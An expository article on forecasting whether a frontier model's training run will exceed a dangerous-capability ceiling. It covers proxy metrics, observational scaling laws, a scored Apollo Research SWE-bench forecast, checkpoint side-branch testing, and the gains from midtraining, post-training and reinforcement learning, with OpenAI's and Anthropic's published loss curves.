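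A combination of the proxies ranks models well. The researchers took 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They used scores on four of the tests to learn how to combine the proxies, then used the combination to rank the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the real scores was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Ranking the models by loss on ordinary web text gave 0.36, and choosing a single proxy gave 0.54.

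Proxies can also rank training data with little compute. Researchers had trained a billion-parameter model on each of 25 text collections. The best proxy, measured on tiny models that used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute, put more than 85% of the pairs of collections in the right order, compared with half for guessing. Ranking the collections as accurately by small models' actual test scores took more than a tenth of the large model's compute.

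The evidence on predicting actual scores is narrower. The researchers used OLMo 3 checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of pretraining to forecast scores at 1.4 million steps. Their forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 points across ten multiple-choice tests, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. Their errors ranged from 0.1 points on MMLU to 6.9 on OpenBookQA, where the curve based on compute was almost exactly right.

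But those ten tests were fairly easy. On the six difficult tests, the researchers extrapolated the proxy to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of the proxy's range, but they didn't convert it into a test score. They haven't tried the method on agent tasks. The forecasts also followed a single 7-billion-parameter model through its training, so they don't show that a developer can predict a large model's scores from small models.

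### Ranking recipes and predicting a level

Suppose three training recipes would produce models that score 35%, 48% and 63% on a test where the capability ceiling is 50%. A method that predicts 12%, 20% and 31% ranks the models correctly, but it wrongly predicts that the third will stay below the ceiling.

Ranking recipes is easier than forecasting their scores because an error that affects every recipe equally doesn't change their order. If small models understate every recipe's final score by about the same amount, the best recipe still ranks first, but its forecast score is too low. In a small test, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that the second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, would start to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. They also predicted, to within 0.1 nats, the loss at which each version would start to improve. A developer who only wanted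 to choose between the two collections of text would have needed only the order.

A ranking can give some information about a model's score if the developer has a finished model to compare it with. If a new model ranks clearly below one that scored 40% on the same test, it is probably under a ceiling of 50%. This is unlikely to help with a target run, which is normally meant to produce a stronger model than any before it. Comparing with the small models doesn't help either, because they all score zero.

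To predict a level, the developer has to know how the substitute measure converts into a score near the ceiling. The developer can learn this only from models that score in that range, and other developers may have already trained some.

### Learning from models that already exist

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzes the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other abilities. A family is a set of models of different sizes from the same developer, such as Llama 2. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a single number per model, roughly a weighted average of its scores, explains nearly 80% of the variation between models. Three numbers per model explain about 97%.

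These numbers, S, connect compute to scores on a harder test:

S ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

log(score/(1 − score)) ≈ β × S + α

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. Within a family, the general-ability number follows a straight line closely (R² above 0.9). The constants β and α belong to the harder test and are the same for all families, so a forecaster can estimate them using models from all families. Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models were enough.

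The team fitted the score equation to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and used it to predict GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks. It describes the prediction as precise. Programming ability mattered most. The team also predicted several emergent abilities from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

This is encouraging for agent tests, but the GPT-4 forecast used GPT-4's own scores on the simpler tests. Before training, a developer would have to predict those scores too. It could do so by running its ladder on tests that small models can already partly solve, fitting θ and ν for its recipe, and then applying β and α from other developers' models. The errors from both equations would add up. If no existing model can do any of the ceiling's tasks, β and α cannot be fitted.

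*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high a model with a given amount of pretraining compute could score after post-training. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, which they call a capability boundary, to results from thousands of models. The curve is meant to lie above 98% of the models' scores at each level of compute. At 10^24 operations, the boundary was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For predicting whether a model will exceed a ceiling, this boundary seems a better guide than the average model's score, because it allows for good post-training.

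The team tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. In four of six tests, the share of new models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But a flat line that ignored compute entirely did not do much worse. Its error averaged 3.6 points over all six tests, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The share also doesn't measure how far the exceptions exceeded the curve, and a leading developer's next model is quite likely to be an exception. The team compared periods only at amounts of compute that both covered, so the tests provide no evidence about training runs larger than any in the record.

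### Scoring Apollo's forecast

In early 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, published a forecast of this kind that can now be compared with the results. The forecast covered three tests, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model edits a project's code to fix each problem, and automatic tests check whether the fix works.

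Apollo used release dates to predict the leading models' Elo ratings, which come from comparisons between pairs of models, and then used those ratings to predict test scores. For the beginning of 2026, it predicted a score of 54% for general-purpose agents with little work put into getting the best out of the model, and 87% for the best agents. It has also given these figures as 55% and 85%.

The closest match to the forecast for simple agents is the SWE-bench leaderboard where every model runs in the same basic agent program. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the results, with Claude Opus 4.5 in first place. For the best agents, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a top score of 81% at the end of 2025.

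| Type of agent | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Best available | 87% | 81% | 6 points too high |

Apollo's forecast for simple agents was poor. It expected them to solve 54% of the tasks, but the best one solved 77%, and even the tenth-best solved 70%. Its forecast for the best agents was reasonably good. People in Epoch AI's survey made much the same mistake as Apollo, with a median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025, but they underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test that Apollo also forecast.

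Apollo had expected a gap of 33 points between the two kinds of agent, but the actual gap was about 4. By 2026, a good model needed much less help from specialized software than Apollo had assumed, probably because developers were training models to work as agents. Apollo had warned that its method didn't account for recent gains from using more computation to run a model. Some of the researchers thought the forecasts were too low, which turned out to be true for simple agents.

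Whether these errors would have mattered depends on the ceiling. The forecast would have missed a crossing if the ceiling had been 60% for simple agents, and caused a brief false alarm if it had been 85% for the best agents. Codesota's *SWE-bench*, a less reliable source that compiles published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as reaching 87.6% by April 2026. By September, Vals AI was reporting 97% for Claude Opus 5 with the same kind of simple agent.

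Flaws in SWE-bench Verified make its scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its problems or solutions during training. According to the Chinese version, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

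Contamination may have raised the real scores, so Apollo's forecast for simple agents could have been closer to the models' true ability than the 23-point error suggests. Faulty tests would have had the opposite effect. Agent software also affects scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a February 2026 upgrade to Epoch's agent program, computing environment and token limits raised scores significantly. A ceiling would need private tasks and a fixed version of the agent program. Otherwise, a forecast could turn out wrong without any change in the model.

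### Why other developers' records fit a new recipe poorly

A curve fitted to other developers' models goes out of date, just as a developer's own scaling law does. With the sixfold yearly gain that Ho estimated, a year-old curve would predict a score of 39% for the invented run, well below the ceiling, when the real score is 63%.

Ruan's method partly avoids this problem because it allows a different relation between compute and ability for each model family. But it assumes that models with the same scores on simple tests will also score the same on the hard one. That stops being true if a developer trains specifically for the kind of task in the hard test. Apollo's forecast depended on a similar assumption about Elo ratings, which may be one reason it was so far off for simple agents.

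Zhang and colleagues estimated that the upper limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems between the earliest and latest models in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Someone using the early records would have concluded that models of this size couldn't do difficult mathematics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe could move the limit, and say their method would detect this when too many new models scored above the old curve, but by then the developer would already have trained the model.

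The record is also incomplete for leading developers' models, which matter most. Nearly all of Zhang's data comes from models with public weights, and leading developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. A developer has full information about its own previous models, so it can check whether a formula based on other companies' models would have predicted its own models' scores on the test that defines the ceiling. If the formula's prediction was 20 points too low for the last model, the developer shouldn't rely on it to conclude that the next one will stay under the ceiling.

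## Testing checkpoints while the run is under way

Once training has begun, the developer can save a checkpoint and test it. The checkpoint has the same size, architecture and training text as the target model, so the developer no longer has to assume that results from small models will hold for large ones. The extrapolation is also much shorter, because a developer halfway through a run only has to predict the effect of doubling the compute.

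However, a developer who tests a checkpoint as it stands will usually underestimate the finished model.

### From a checkpoint to an updated forecast

To correct for this, the developer finishes a copy of the checkpoint while the main run continues:

1. Before training, it registers a predicted loss and score for several points along the run, as well as for the end.
2. At one of these points, it saves a checkpoint and copies it to a side branch.
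3. It trains the branch a little further while lowering the learning rate to near zero, as it will at the end of the main run. If it plans to use special data late in the run, the branch trains on some of that data.
4. It gives the branch a short course of post-training, so that the model can follow instructions and use tools.
5. It runs the ceiling's test under the registered conditions.
6. It compares the result with the prediction for that point and updates the forecast for the end.

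In the invented example, the formulas predict a task loss of 1.671 and a score of 54% for the base model at half the planned compute. Suppose the branch, tested before step 4, has a task loss of 1.690 and scores 45%. The developer raises the whole predicted loss curve by the difference, 0.019, which lowers the forecast score for the end of the run from 63% to 54%.

The probability of exceeding the 50% ceiling can rise even when a checkpoint moves the forecast closer to the ceiling. Before the run, the developer assumed a standard deviation of 0.04 for the error in the final loss, which gave a probability of 75%. If the checkpoint reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, the probability rises to about 79%, because the forecast is much more certain even though it is closer to the ceiling.

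### How a high learning rate hides progress

Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. *MiniCPM* (2024) reports that in a small model trained this way, the weights change a lot before the rate starts to fall, but the loss barely improves. Once the rate starts to fall, the weights change less and the loss drops faster. Large adjustments probably keep carrying the weights past their best values, and smaller ones let them settle.

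*Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) expresses this as a formula:

loss = L₀ + A/S₁^α − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, and S₂ grows as the learning rate falls. While the rate is constant, only the S₁ term lowers the loss, and it does so slowly. During the decay, the S₂ term has a much larger effect.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) used side branches in a real training run, for a Japanese open model with 8.6 billion parameters. The team lowered the learning rate to zero on branches ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and test scores on each branch rose quickly once the rate began to fall. The team then trained the model on a new mixture with more mathematics and code. Scores on the raw checkpoints improved gradually, then rose sharply during the final learning-rate decay, which covered only about the last 4% of pretraining.

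Researchers disagree about whether a fixed correction could replace the branch. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the decay lowered the loss by a constant 2.45%, but it studied diffusion models, which don't generate text by next-token prediction. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu et al., 2026) tested ordinary language models over a wide range of settings and found that the drop varied with model size, amount of text, learning rate and batch size. The drop was generally larger with higher learning rates and smaller batches. This evidence is more relevant to a frontier run and suggests that a developer should measure the drop on its own model.

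The correction has to be accurate because little other improvement remains late in a run. With Epoch's constants and the best model size for 10^26 operations, the loss falls by only about 0.009 nats between the halfway point and the end. A correction of 2.45% would be about 0.047 nats, roughly five times as much, so getting it wrong by a fifth would produce an error about as large as the whole gain from the second half of the training text.

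The branch should also use the same decay length as the final model. In trials before their main run, Liu's team found that longer decays gave better results over the range they tested, so a branch with a shorter decay may still look too weak. The older cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually throughout the run, so its checkpoints are already partly decayed, by different amounts, which makes their scores harder to compare.

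Branches can take little compute or a great deal. Each of Liu's branches used about 210 billion tokens, or 2% of the model's pretraining text. Ajroldi's team, which made many branches at each model size, estimates that decay runs used about 79% of its compute.

### Averaging checkpoints as a cheaper substitute

A developer can imitate learning-rate decay without further training by averaging the weights of recent checkpoints. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works. Suppose the developer averages five checkpoints equally. Four of the five include the change that training made between the first checkpoint and the second, so the average includes 4/5 of that change. It includes 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5 of the next three changes. Later changes count for less, as they would with a falling learning rate. The match is only approximate, because training at a lower rate would also have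 produced different changes.

Tian's team trained a model with 16.3 billion parameters on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then continued for another 400 billion tokens in two separate branches, one with a falling learning rate and one with the same constant rate. The best checkpoint from the falling-rate branch had an average score of 62.7 across the team's tests. The best model made by averaging checkpoints from the constant-rate branch scored 64.0.

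Averaging checkpoints can produce a stronger model than the learning-rate decay it imitates. If the developer might average checkpoints at the end of the target run, it should also average them in its checkpoint tests, or the forecast may be too low. But averaging doesn't show what new data or post-training will add.

### Late data and post-training

Developers often save their best data for midtraining, a short stage after the main pretraining, and usually lower the learning rate during it. The OLMo models show how much this can change a score, because their developers published checkpoints from every stage. *How2Everything* (2026) tested these checkpoints on writing instructions for practical tasks, such as cooking a dish or maintaining a machine. The score is the percentage of answers in which a judge model found no critical mistake.

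| Model | End of pretraining | After midtraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 17.7 | 35.5 | 40.6 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 21.6 | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 31.0 | 38.3 | 43.2 |

The later stages added 22.8 points to the larger OLMo 2 model but only 12.2 to the OLMo 3 model of the same size. A developer who added OLMo 2's gain to OLMo 3's score at the end of pretraining would have predicted a final score of 53.8, which would have been a false alarm if the ceiling were 50. Applying OLMo 3's gain to OLMo 2 would have given a prediction more than 10 points too low.

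The effect also depends on the test. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that midtraining raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7, but its MMLU score only from 71.7 to 76.9. The 69.7 came from averaging the weights of two midtraining runs, which scored 66.8 and 65.4 separately. Each run used 100 billion tokens, compared with 5.5 trillion in the main stage. A later stage that taught the model to handle long documents lowered the mathematics score to 61.4, so a developer can't assume that every stage will raise scores.

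Post-training can matter even more. The OLMo 3 base model scored 43% on a set of competition mathematics problems. After supervised fine-tuning on examples with long written reasoning, it scored 96% on a closely related test, where it could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The conditions differ too much to show how much fine-tuning alone contributed, but the results show why a base checkpoint's score is a poor guide to whether a finished reasoning model will exceed a ceiling. The short post-training in step 4 should therefore include examples with long written reasoning. It still leaves out most of the gain from a full course of reinforcement learning, which needs its own forecast.

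### Extending the run's own curve

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* that checkpoints can help predict later scores. They tested checkpoints of six models from the open OPT family, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. Average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench followed almost the same curve against perplexity for every model size. Perplexity was a better guide to accuracy than model size or training compute.

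Xia's team also looked at six tasks on which scores jumped between final models of different sizes, and found that the scores rose smoothly during a single run. Checkpoints can therefore fill gaps between model sizes, like the one in GPT-3's addition scores. But scores on individual tasks fluctuated considerably during training, and the study covered only multiple-choice tests and one family of models. Baherwani's team later found narrow skills that appeared between one checkpoint and the next.

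A newer method learns from many past runs how scores tend to develop. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the checkpoint scores of 144 open training runs. The models in those runs had between 90 million and 1 billion parameters, and the team tested them on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts a range of scores for a later point in a new run, using the scores from the first part of the run and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint assigns to 256,000 tokens of text.

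NeuNeu predicted the rest of each test run from the first 20%, with an average error of 1.99 points, against 3.56 for S-curves based on loss. The S-curves had the advantage of using the run's true later losses, but they didn't use its early scores. A version of NeuNeu without any loss data kept about 90% of the improvement. This suggests that a run's early scores are very informative, though some of the gain probably came from NeuNeu being a more flexible model.

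NeuNeu also did well on runs unlike those it was trained on, including runs of models with up to 12 billion parameters and of one model that was not a pure transformer. Its average error was 0.5 points on the HellaSwag test and 5.3 on BoolQ.

NeuNeu's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores, so 22.4% fell outside instead of the intended 20%. If the top of an interval is exactly at the ceiling, the developer would expect a 10% chance of exceeding it. The real chance is about 11% if the misses are split evenly between high and low, or about 12% if all the extra misses are high.

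That shortfall is small, and a developer could allow for it, but the average may hide a larger one on hard tests. All the tasks were classification tasks, and the team warns that tests that require a written answer may behave differently. NeuNeu predicts the scores of later checkpoints, so it can't account for later post-training. It would probably also miss a sharp rise during a final decay if the runs it learned from had none.

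### Noise between neighboring checkpoints

Scores can move up and down from one checkpoint to the next without any lasting change in ability. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models. They also trained 20 such models with different starting weights or data orders, and found that tests whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs. A developer can't afford to repeat a frontier run, but it can use the variation between checkpoints in a single run to estimate how much a score depends on luck.

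When the team forecast the scores of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the errors tended to be larger on noisier tests, with a correlation of 0.65 across 30 tests. The researchers suggest that this noise sets a lower limit on forecast error, since any smaller error would be due to chance. Averaging the results of several checkpoints from each small model improved the forecasts on 20 of the 30 tests and cut the error on GSM8K from 7.5% to 3.9%.

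Some tests are so noisy that the score alone is of little use for small models. On GSM8K, the gap in score between the best and worst of 25 models with one billion parameters each was only 1.2 times the standard deviation of the checkpoint noise. The gap in task loss was 7 times the noise. A developer should therefore record both score and task loss at each checkpoint.

A test with few tasks adds uncertainty. In the invented example, the predicted score rises by only about 2 points between halfway and 60% of the way through the run. If the ceiling's test has 200 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 3.5 points, so testing once at each of these two checkpoints couldn't reliably show whether the model was still improving as forecast.

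### How far the run advances during a test

A checkpoint result describes the model as it was when the developer saved the checkpoint. According to Ettinger and colleagues, producing the first 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on up to 1,024 chips. Midtraining took 1.5 days, the long-document stage one day and post-training about nine. Putting a checkpoint through all three stages on a side branch would take about 11.5 days, during which the main run would complete more than a quarter of its pretraining.

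The dangerous-capability test would begin only then. Little public information is available about how long a full test takes, but if it took two weeks, the results for a halfway checkpoint would arrive after pretraining had ended.

The same delays would be a serious problem in the invented run. A branch made a quarter of the way through would score about 45%, safely under the ceiling. The main run would pass the ceiling at about 36% of its planned compute, but the developer wouldn't have the branch's result until the main run was more than four-fifths complete. A branch made at that point would score about 61%.

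This estimate may be too pessimistic. OLMo's nine days of post-training included repeated attempts with different settings, which a quick test could skip. Frontier runs can also last for months. But the branch needs its own chips, and testing can use a lot of compute. Ettinger's team used 10% to 20% of its compute on evaluation while developing the post-training recipe for its 7-billion-parameter model.

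While waiting for a full test result, the developer can run short automated tests on averaged checkpoints or pause the main run. If it does neither, it has to compare the ceiling with the score it expects the model to reach by the time the test ends.

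## Capability that reinforcement learning adds and the loss does not show

Brief post-training on a side branch leaves out most of the capability that full reinforcement learning (RL) adds. Outsiders had little idea how large that gain could be until November and December 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published their models' pretraining losses. Some of these models have almost the same loss but very different abilities.

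### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code. Text from the internet would be a poor choice, because a model may have seen it in training, and a change that only helps the model memorize would then look like a gain in intelligence. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* called the internal codebase the best held-out text they had, and said they joked that a model "is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

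A log-perplexity can be converted into a typical probability for the correct next token. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and the larger GPT-4.5 about 0.876, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Those losses correspond to probabilities of 40% and 42%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about 50%.

Pachocki doesn't know which abilities those will be, and Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss applies to the levels OpenAI has already passed. People can match abilities to losses afterwards. For example, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved "NS", presumably the Navier–Stokes problem. But someone told GPT-6.2's loss a year earlier would have had no formula for predicting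 such a proof from it.

Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a bigger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

### What the old trend would have missed

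Cotra and Denain's rates of 0.022 and 0.156 a year are the slopes of two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They work at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. With so few models, the result depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now estimates the speed-up at roughly four to ten times.

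Extending the old line from February to November would have predicted a fall in loss of 0.017, while the new line gives a fall of 0.117. The difference of 0.10 is more than four years of progress at the old rate. At that rate, OpenAI would need about nine years to get from a loss of 0.90 to 0.70, compared with about 15 months at the new rate.

An error of that size would ruin a forecast for a capability ceiling. On the invented developer's S-curve, a task loss 0.10 lower than predicted turns a predicted score of 30% into 76%. (Loss on OpenAI's code and loss on a test's answers are different quantities, so this is only a rough guide to the scale.)

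Outsiders disagree about why the loss began to fall faster. Mowshowitz takes the data as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably continue to. If research is getting faster, perhaps because AI models do more of it, the steeper trend could continue for years, and forecasters should discard the old one.

gw prefers a duller explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had plenty of unused computing power for bigger runs. gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four, so there was time for the scale-up. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but regards it as the explanation that others have to beat.

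The arithmetic gives gw's account some support. If the same improvements had reached OpenAI's models evenly from February 2024, the loss would have fallen by about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate rather than seven times. If gw is right, the steep fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog of improvements, so a forecaster who extrapolated the new trend would raise false alarms.

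Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. OpenAI also may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o, which has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. Without a correction, the change would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the old line too flat, but it can't explain a steep fall that began two years later.

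Ord has also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better than they are on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the losses of the base models of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, so this problem is probably minor.

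Anthropic's curve helps a little in choosing between the explanations. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. That suggests both companies sped up modestly and OpenAI also did a good deal of catching up.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wishes for a plot of OpenAI's losses against training compute instead of dates. Such a plot, which OpenAI can make for itself, would show whether the new models are further along the old scaling curve because they are bigger, or below it because the recipe is better.

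### Equal losses, unequal scores

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own losses and a comparison between loss and general capability. For the second he used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one number. oaoage lists these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
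| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss by a clear margin, but o1 and o3 score higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

The first and last rows give a rough estimate of how much the ECI score rises as loss falls. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate o3, whose loss is only 0.002 below GPT-4o's, should have scored about 128. It scored 21 points more than that. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the gap equals about a year and a half of industry progress.

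The choice of index makes little difference. Epoch's own scores are 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. The table can't show how much of the gap is due to RL alone, because o1 and o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and so use far more computation per question than GPT-4o does. RL taught them to use that computation well. For a ceiling, the distinction between training and extra computation matters only if the test conditions limit how much a model may write.

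In 2026, the GPT-4.5 conversion rate from loss to ECI points errs in the opposite direction. At that rate, the 0.117 fall in loss since February should have added about 42 points to ECI in nine months. ECI would have risen by 10 to 12 points at its usual pace, and neither it nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend. Even a perfect forecast of the loss, converted at the GPT-4.5 rate, would have raised a false alarm.

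Techkoll describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered on 5 December. Models differ in the quality of their pretraining and in how well they use additional output tokens, and the balance between the two has changed at OpenAI. Neither index limits the length of a model's output. If better use of long answers drove the gains of 2024 and 2025, and better pretraining drove more of those in 2026, such an index could rise steadily while the loss curve bent sharply. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports. If it's right, a test with a tight limit on output would have followed the loss more closely than ECI did.

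Ivanov made a broader estimate of what the loss leaves out, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. His linear formula for predicting a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date explained 90% of the variation in scores. In this fit, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher at equal loss (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress happened at constant loss.

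A forecaster could use this as a correction, adding about 7 points for each year since the last model used to fit the formula. I expect the correction to be too small when a new method arrives. Ivanov's estimate doesn't include the step from an ordinary chatbot to a reasoning model, because all 19 models were already reasoning models. OpenAI took that step in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1, when the score rose by 15.5 points and the correction would have added only 4. Ivanov also doubts whether the rate applies to the leading closed models.

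The date of such a step differs between companies. In a second analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and leading companies turned to RL. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that this was a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the top of the index. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up until late 2025, when their rate of growth also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving later.

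If so, Anthropic could have made a wrong prediction from either trend. The industry's new rate would have been too high for Anthropic's models in early 2025, and Anthropic's own past rate would have been too low a year later. A company knows when it is about to increase its RL, so it can at least see that neither trend applies.

Loss is still informative about new base models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

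### Why the two companies' losses cannot be compared

Each company measures loss on its own code, and one codebase may be easier to predict than another. The companies also use different tokenizers. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,200 nats on the same file. If one tokenizer splits the file into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, the first model's loss is 0.92 nats per token and the second's is 0.75. Someone who mistook this gap for a difference in ability would think the second model was years ahead.

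oaoage and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, both repeat Kaplan's warning about this. oaoage adds that the slopes are still comparable, and Faisal adds that the shapes are. Shapes seem safer to compare, because the finer tokenizer in the example shrinks every change in loss by the same factor as the loss itself. Progress of 0.10 nats on the first scale would appear as 0.08 on the second, but the curve would bend on the same date.

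Ivanov's method avoids both problems. He measured every model's loss on the same texts, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted it so that it didn't depend on the tokenizer. He could do this because the models' weights are public. For closed models, the companies would have to run the measurement themselves on an agreed text that none of them had trained on.

A developer forecasting its own next model needs none of this if it keeps its text and tokenizer fixed. But it cannot directly apply another company's results. If OpenAI found that some dangerous ability appeared at a loss of 0.75, Anthropic could not assume that the ability would appear at the same loss in its own models.

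### Forecasting the gain from reinforcement learning

For pretraining, forecasters have a formula with a long record. The best-known candidate for RL comes from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It describes how the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, rises with the compute C spent on RL:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

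R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the level at which it flattens out. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. On a logarithmic compute axis, this is another S-curve. Khatri's team also tried a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, but the S-curve gave much more stable fits.

The team measured the pass rate every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. It fitted the formula only to data from after about 1,500 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), so the formula doesn't cover the start of a run. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours and that the method extrapolates reliably from early, low-compute runs to large ones.

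A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supports a more limited claim. It compares the S-curve with a simpler law, in which the pass rate rises by the same amount each time the compute doubles. Both laws matched the runs used for fitting almost perfectly (average R² above 0.99). Their forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute of those runs, both in mathematics and for the average over all subjects. The forecasts varied more on coding and planning tasks because RL training there was noisier. Capability ceilings are more likely to concern such tasks than school mathematics.

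An invented RL run shows why a forecast can be good at twice the compute and useless at twenty times. I chose the constants so that all three curves pass through the same points at 2,000 and 5,000 GPU-hours:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | S-curve levelling off at 60% | S-curve levelling off at 90% | Equal gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 3,000 | 29.2% | 29.1% | 29.6% |
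| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 41.1% | 38.4% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 51.0% | 43.4% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 73.6% | 55.1% |

A developer who has data only up to 5,000 GPU-hours can't tell these curves apart. Even with 16,000 attempts per measurement, as in Khatri's setup, the standard error is up to 0.4 points, about as large as the biggest difference between the curves in that range. The forecasts still agree to within 3 points at 10,000 GPU-hours, but at 100,000 they range from 55% to 74%. A close fit to the data doesn't show which curve is right, as was also the case with the competing laws for pretraining loss.

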